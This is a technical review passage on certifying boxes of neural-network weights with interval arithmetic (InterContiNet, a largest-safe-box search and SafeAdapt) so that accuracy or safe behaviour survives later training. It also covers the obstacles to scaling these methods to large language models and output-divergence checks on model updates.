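A certified region is a set of combinations of weight values, all proven to meet a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on certain data. Most certified regions are boxes, in which each weight has its own interval. Because the proof covers every combination in the region, it accounts for the effects of changing several weights together, which a ranking of individual weights can miss.

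The proofs use interval arithmetic. Suppose a unit has inputs of 2 and −1, with a first weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and a second between 0.4 and 0.6. The first product lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and the second between −0.6 and −0.4, so the output lies between 1.2 and 1.8. The next layer multiplies this interval by the intervals of its own weights, and this continues through the last layer. The prediction is safe if the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case, as in the certificates from Weng and colleagues.

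Interval arithmetic overstates the range because it does not track where values come from. If a later unit subtracts that output from itself, the true result is always 0, but the calculated range is −0.6 to 0.6.

### Nested boxes for successive tasks

Wołczyk and colleagues used interval arithmetic to limit how much a network forgets as it learns new tasks. Their method, InterContiNet, trains in two phases:

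1. Train the centre of each weight's interval on the current task. From the second task onward, the centre can't leave the interval from the previous task.
2. Fix the centres, start with the widest intervals that fit inside the previous box, and shrink them until the worst-case accuracy on the current task reaches a chosen share of the actual accuracy.

Every new box lies inside all the earlier ones, so the earlier guarantees still hold. In one experiment on clothing images, the network reached 95.3 percent accuracy on the first task. With a required share of 95 percent, its accuracy on that task could not fall below about 90.5 percent, whatever the later tasks were.

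This guarantee applies only to the training examples. It also takes away some of the network's ability to learn, because a box can only shrink. With a required share of 5 percent, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90 percent throughout the experiment, far higher than the method guaranteed.

An interval calculation takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary pass, but InterContiNet needs it only in the second phase. The method also stores two extra numbers per weight, or 14 billion for a model with seven billion weights. It doesn't work with batch normalisation, because that uses running averages that are unknown in advance. Wołczyk and colleagues expect guarantees to remain possible with layer normalisation, which BERT uses, but they hadn't tested it.

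### Searching for the largest safe box

InterContiNet finds a valid box, but not necessarily a large one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead set up the search as an optimisation problem. If φ is a score for which lower is better, such as one minus accuracy, and δ is the highest acceptable average, the task is to

maximise the size of T, subject to: average φ(θ′) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

where T is a connected region that contains the current weights. Finding the best region of any shape is intractable, so they restrict T to simple shapes. They name boxes and zonotopes, which are like slanted boxes and can express that two weights may move only together, but the algorithm they describe in detail uses boxes.

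Interval arithmetic supplies an upper bound on the average of φ, and the algorithm then searches for a balance between size and safety in the expression

size of T + λ · (δ − upper bound on average φ)

The search alternates between adjusting the box to raise this value and adjusting λ, which should grow while the box breaks the requirement. The paper prints both steps with the opposite sign. The search may stop slightly outside the requirement, so a final calculation certifies the finished box.

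After each proposed update, the developer clips any weight that falls outside the finished box back to its nearest limit. This clipping is always the last step, so the certificate holds for any training data and any learning algorithm. To cover several tasks, the developer either uses the overlap of their boxes or keeps some old data and computes a new box around the current weights.

A smaller box is sometimes more useful than the largest one. In the experiments, the search tended to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output and leave almost no room for the weights that the next task needed. The team therefore saved boxes at several points during the search and later chose among them.

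They also tested whether freezing some weights during the search would give the others a more useful box. On the ten-class digit test, accuracy on the second task was 20 percent without freezing. Freezing the 5 percent of weights most important to the first task raised it to 39 percent, but freezing half of the weights lowered it to 14 percent. When the team used sample data from the second task to choose which weights to leave free, accuracy reached 73 percent with 82.5 percent of the weights frozen. The results varied widely over 15 runs, but they suggest that information about the next task can be more useful for choosing which weights to freeze than information about the earlier one.

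A certificate based on a sample needs a further correction before it applies to new examples from the same source. For N examples and a permitted failure probability of β, the guaranteed accuracy falls by

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the formula gives 3.9 percentage points. It is valid only if the examples were not used to train the model or choose the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues specify held-out data, but their pseudocode uses the same dataset for training and the search.

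Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training. The paper attributes most of the overhead to the search for the box, but the search took 13 of the 27 seconds added to ordinary training, slightly less than half.

### SafeAdapt and lists of unsafe actions

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. They start with a trained agent and a rule that marks unsafe actions, such as stepping towards a hole in a frozen lake. The developer lists every position in which at least one action is unsafe, then finds the half-widths αᵢ of a box around the current weights by solving

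maximise Σ log αᵢ, subject to: worst-case safety score in the box ≥ δ

The sum of logarithms measures the volume of the box. In a linear unit with a fixed worst-case budget, maximising this sum gives εⱼ = c/|xⱼ|, which is the rule of equal effects. In a deeper network, the interval calculation replaces the input sizes.

The safety score for a position is the total probability of its safe actions. If m actions are safe and their total probability is above m/(1 + m), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + m). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(1 + m), so the most likely action must be safe. With three safe actions, this guarantee requires a total above 75 percent.

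The developer then trains the agent on a new task and clips every weight to its interval after each step. In the frozen-lake experiments, the new task had holes in different places. The table shows how safe the agent remained on the original task and how often it succeeded at the new one.

| Layout and method | Original positions with a safe choice | Original-task runs without an unsafe step | Success on the new task |
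|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, no protection | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 × 4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 × 4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, no protection | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The paper reports averages over ten runs, although 12 and 88 percent are more consistent with eight. Anisimov and colleagues list only one strength for the EWC penalty. A stronger penalty might have preserved more safety, but it wouldn't have guaranteed it.

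SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only the original task. It also requires a finite list of positions, at least one safe action in each, and an agent that always takes its most likely action. Language models meet none of these conditions in ordinary use. The number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, nobody can label every next token as safe or unsafe, and most systems choose tokens partly at random.

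### How far this is from a large language model

The certified networks are very small. Some of the counts below are calculated from the described architectures:

| Work | Weights inside the region | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wołczyk and colleagues | about 480,000 for digits and clothing; also AlexNet, an older image network | accuracy on training examples from earlier tasks |
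| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | at most about 65,000 for digits | accuracy on earlier tasks |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | a linear layer on top of a frozen language model | accuracy in detecting hate speech or judging sentiment |
| Anisimov and colleagues | about 5,600 to 73,000 | a safe action in every listed position |

A model with seven billion weights is nearly 15,000 times as large as the digit network that Wołczyk and colleagues used. The experiments with language models don't test updates at that scale, because the models only converted each text into a fixed vector. Only a separate layer with a few thousand weights was updated.

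The main obstacle is that the bounds become too loose in deep and wide networks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that InterContiNet's settings for adjusting the intervals ranged from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰, which they attribute to this looseness. Transformers would loosen the bounds further, because gated blocks multiply two uncertain values and normalisation divides by another. Swish also sometimes falls as its input rises, so bounding its output takes more than evaluating the two ends of an interval. Computing time is a smaller problem, since one interval calculation takes at most about four times as long as an ordinary pass.

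Loose bounds also affect how much each weight can change within the box. Errors from early layers pass through more steps than errors from later layers, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect a deep network's early layers to be practically frozen. Most known super weights are in early layers, so this would restrict them, but it would restrict the ordinary weights around them just as much. The size of a certified interval therefore depends on how loose the bounds are as well as how sensitive the weight is.

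*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether any setting of the weights within a box makes a network unsafe. It treats a weight that the network uses in several places as one number, so a change affects all of them. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes how to compute, from the training data, intervals that contain every weight value training could reach if someone altered up to k examples. If those intervals lay inside a certified box, no such alteration could make the model break the requirement.

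### Limits on the model's outputs

A developer can instead limit how much the model's answers change. Before accepting an update, the developer runs the old and new models on a fixed set of prompts and compares their next-token probabilities. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p · log(p / p′)

where p is a token's probability in the old model and p′ its probability in the new one. If the divergence at one position is 0.02, the probability of any group of tokens has changed by at most 10 percentage points. Over a long answer, the differences add up. At an average of 0.02 per token, 500 tokens give a total of 10, which is too high to guarantee anything about the answer as a whole.

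Experiments on small networks suggest that preserving outputs can work better than preserving weights. Wołczyk and colleagues included a method called Learning without Forgetting, which penalises differences between the old and new networks' outputs on the new data. These are the average accuracies, in percent, after five tasks with small colour photographs:

| Setting | No protection | EWC | InterContiNet | Learning without Forgetting |
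|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task known | 64.7 | 67.3 | 72.6 | 93.0 |
| Two answers | 69.2 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 77.0 |
| Ten classes | 15.6 | 11.8 | 19.1 | 13.9 |

Preserving outputs worked best in two of the three settings, and in the easiest one it nearly matched a network trained on all the tasks together (93.1 percent). But Learning without Forgetting also only penalizes changes to the outputs. A firm limit would reject any update whose measured change is too large.

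Such a test doesn't require knowing which weights are sensitive, and it accounts for all joint effects on the prompts it includes, but it doesn't directly cover other prompts. A limit calibrated only on perplexity may not protect refusals or other safety behaviour. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that fine-tuning can erode this behaviour even when users have no harmful intent.

Repeated testing also weakens the statistical guarantee. Testing one update on 1,000 random prompts measures its average score to within 3.9 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. If the developer tests 1,000 successive updates, each on a fresh sample of that size, and wants 95 percent confidence that every result is within the margin of error, that margin rises to 7.0 points.

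Testing outputs is also much slower than checking weights. For a controller with 240 weights, Scrivens measured 0.01 milliseconds for the distance check and 410 milliseconds for the full safety test. A developer could therefore check the weights after every update and test the outputs less often, keeping the last version that passed in case the next one fails.
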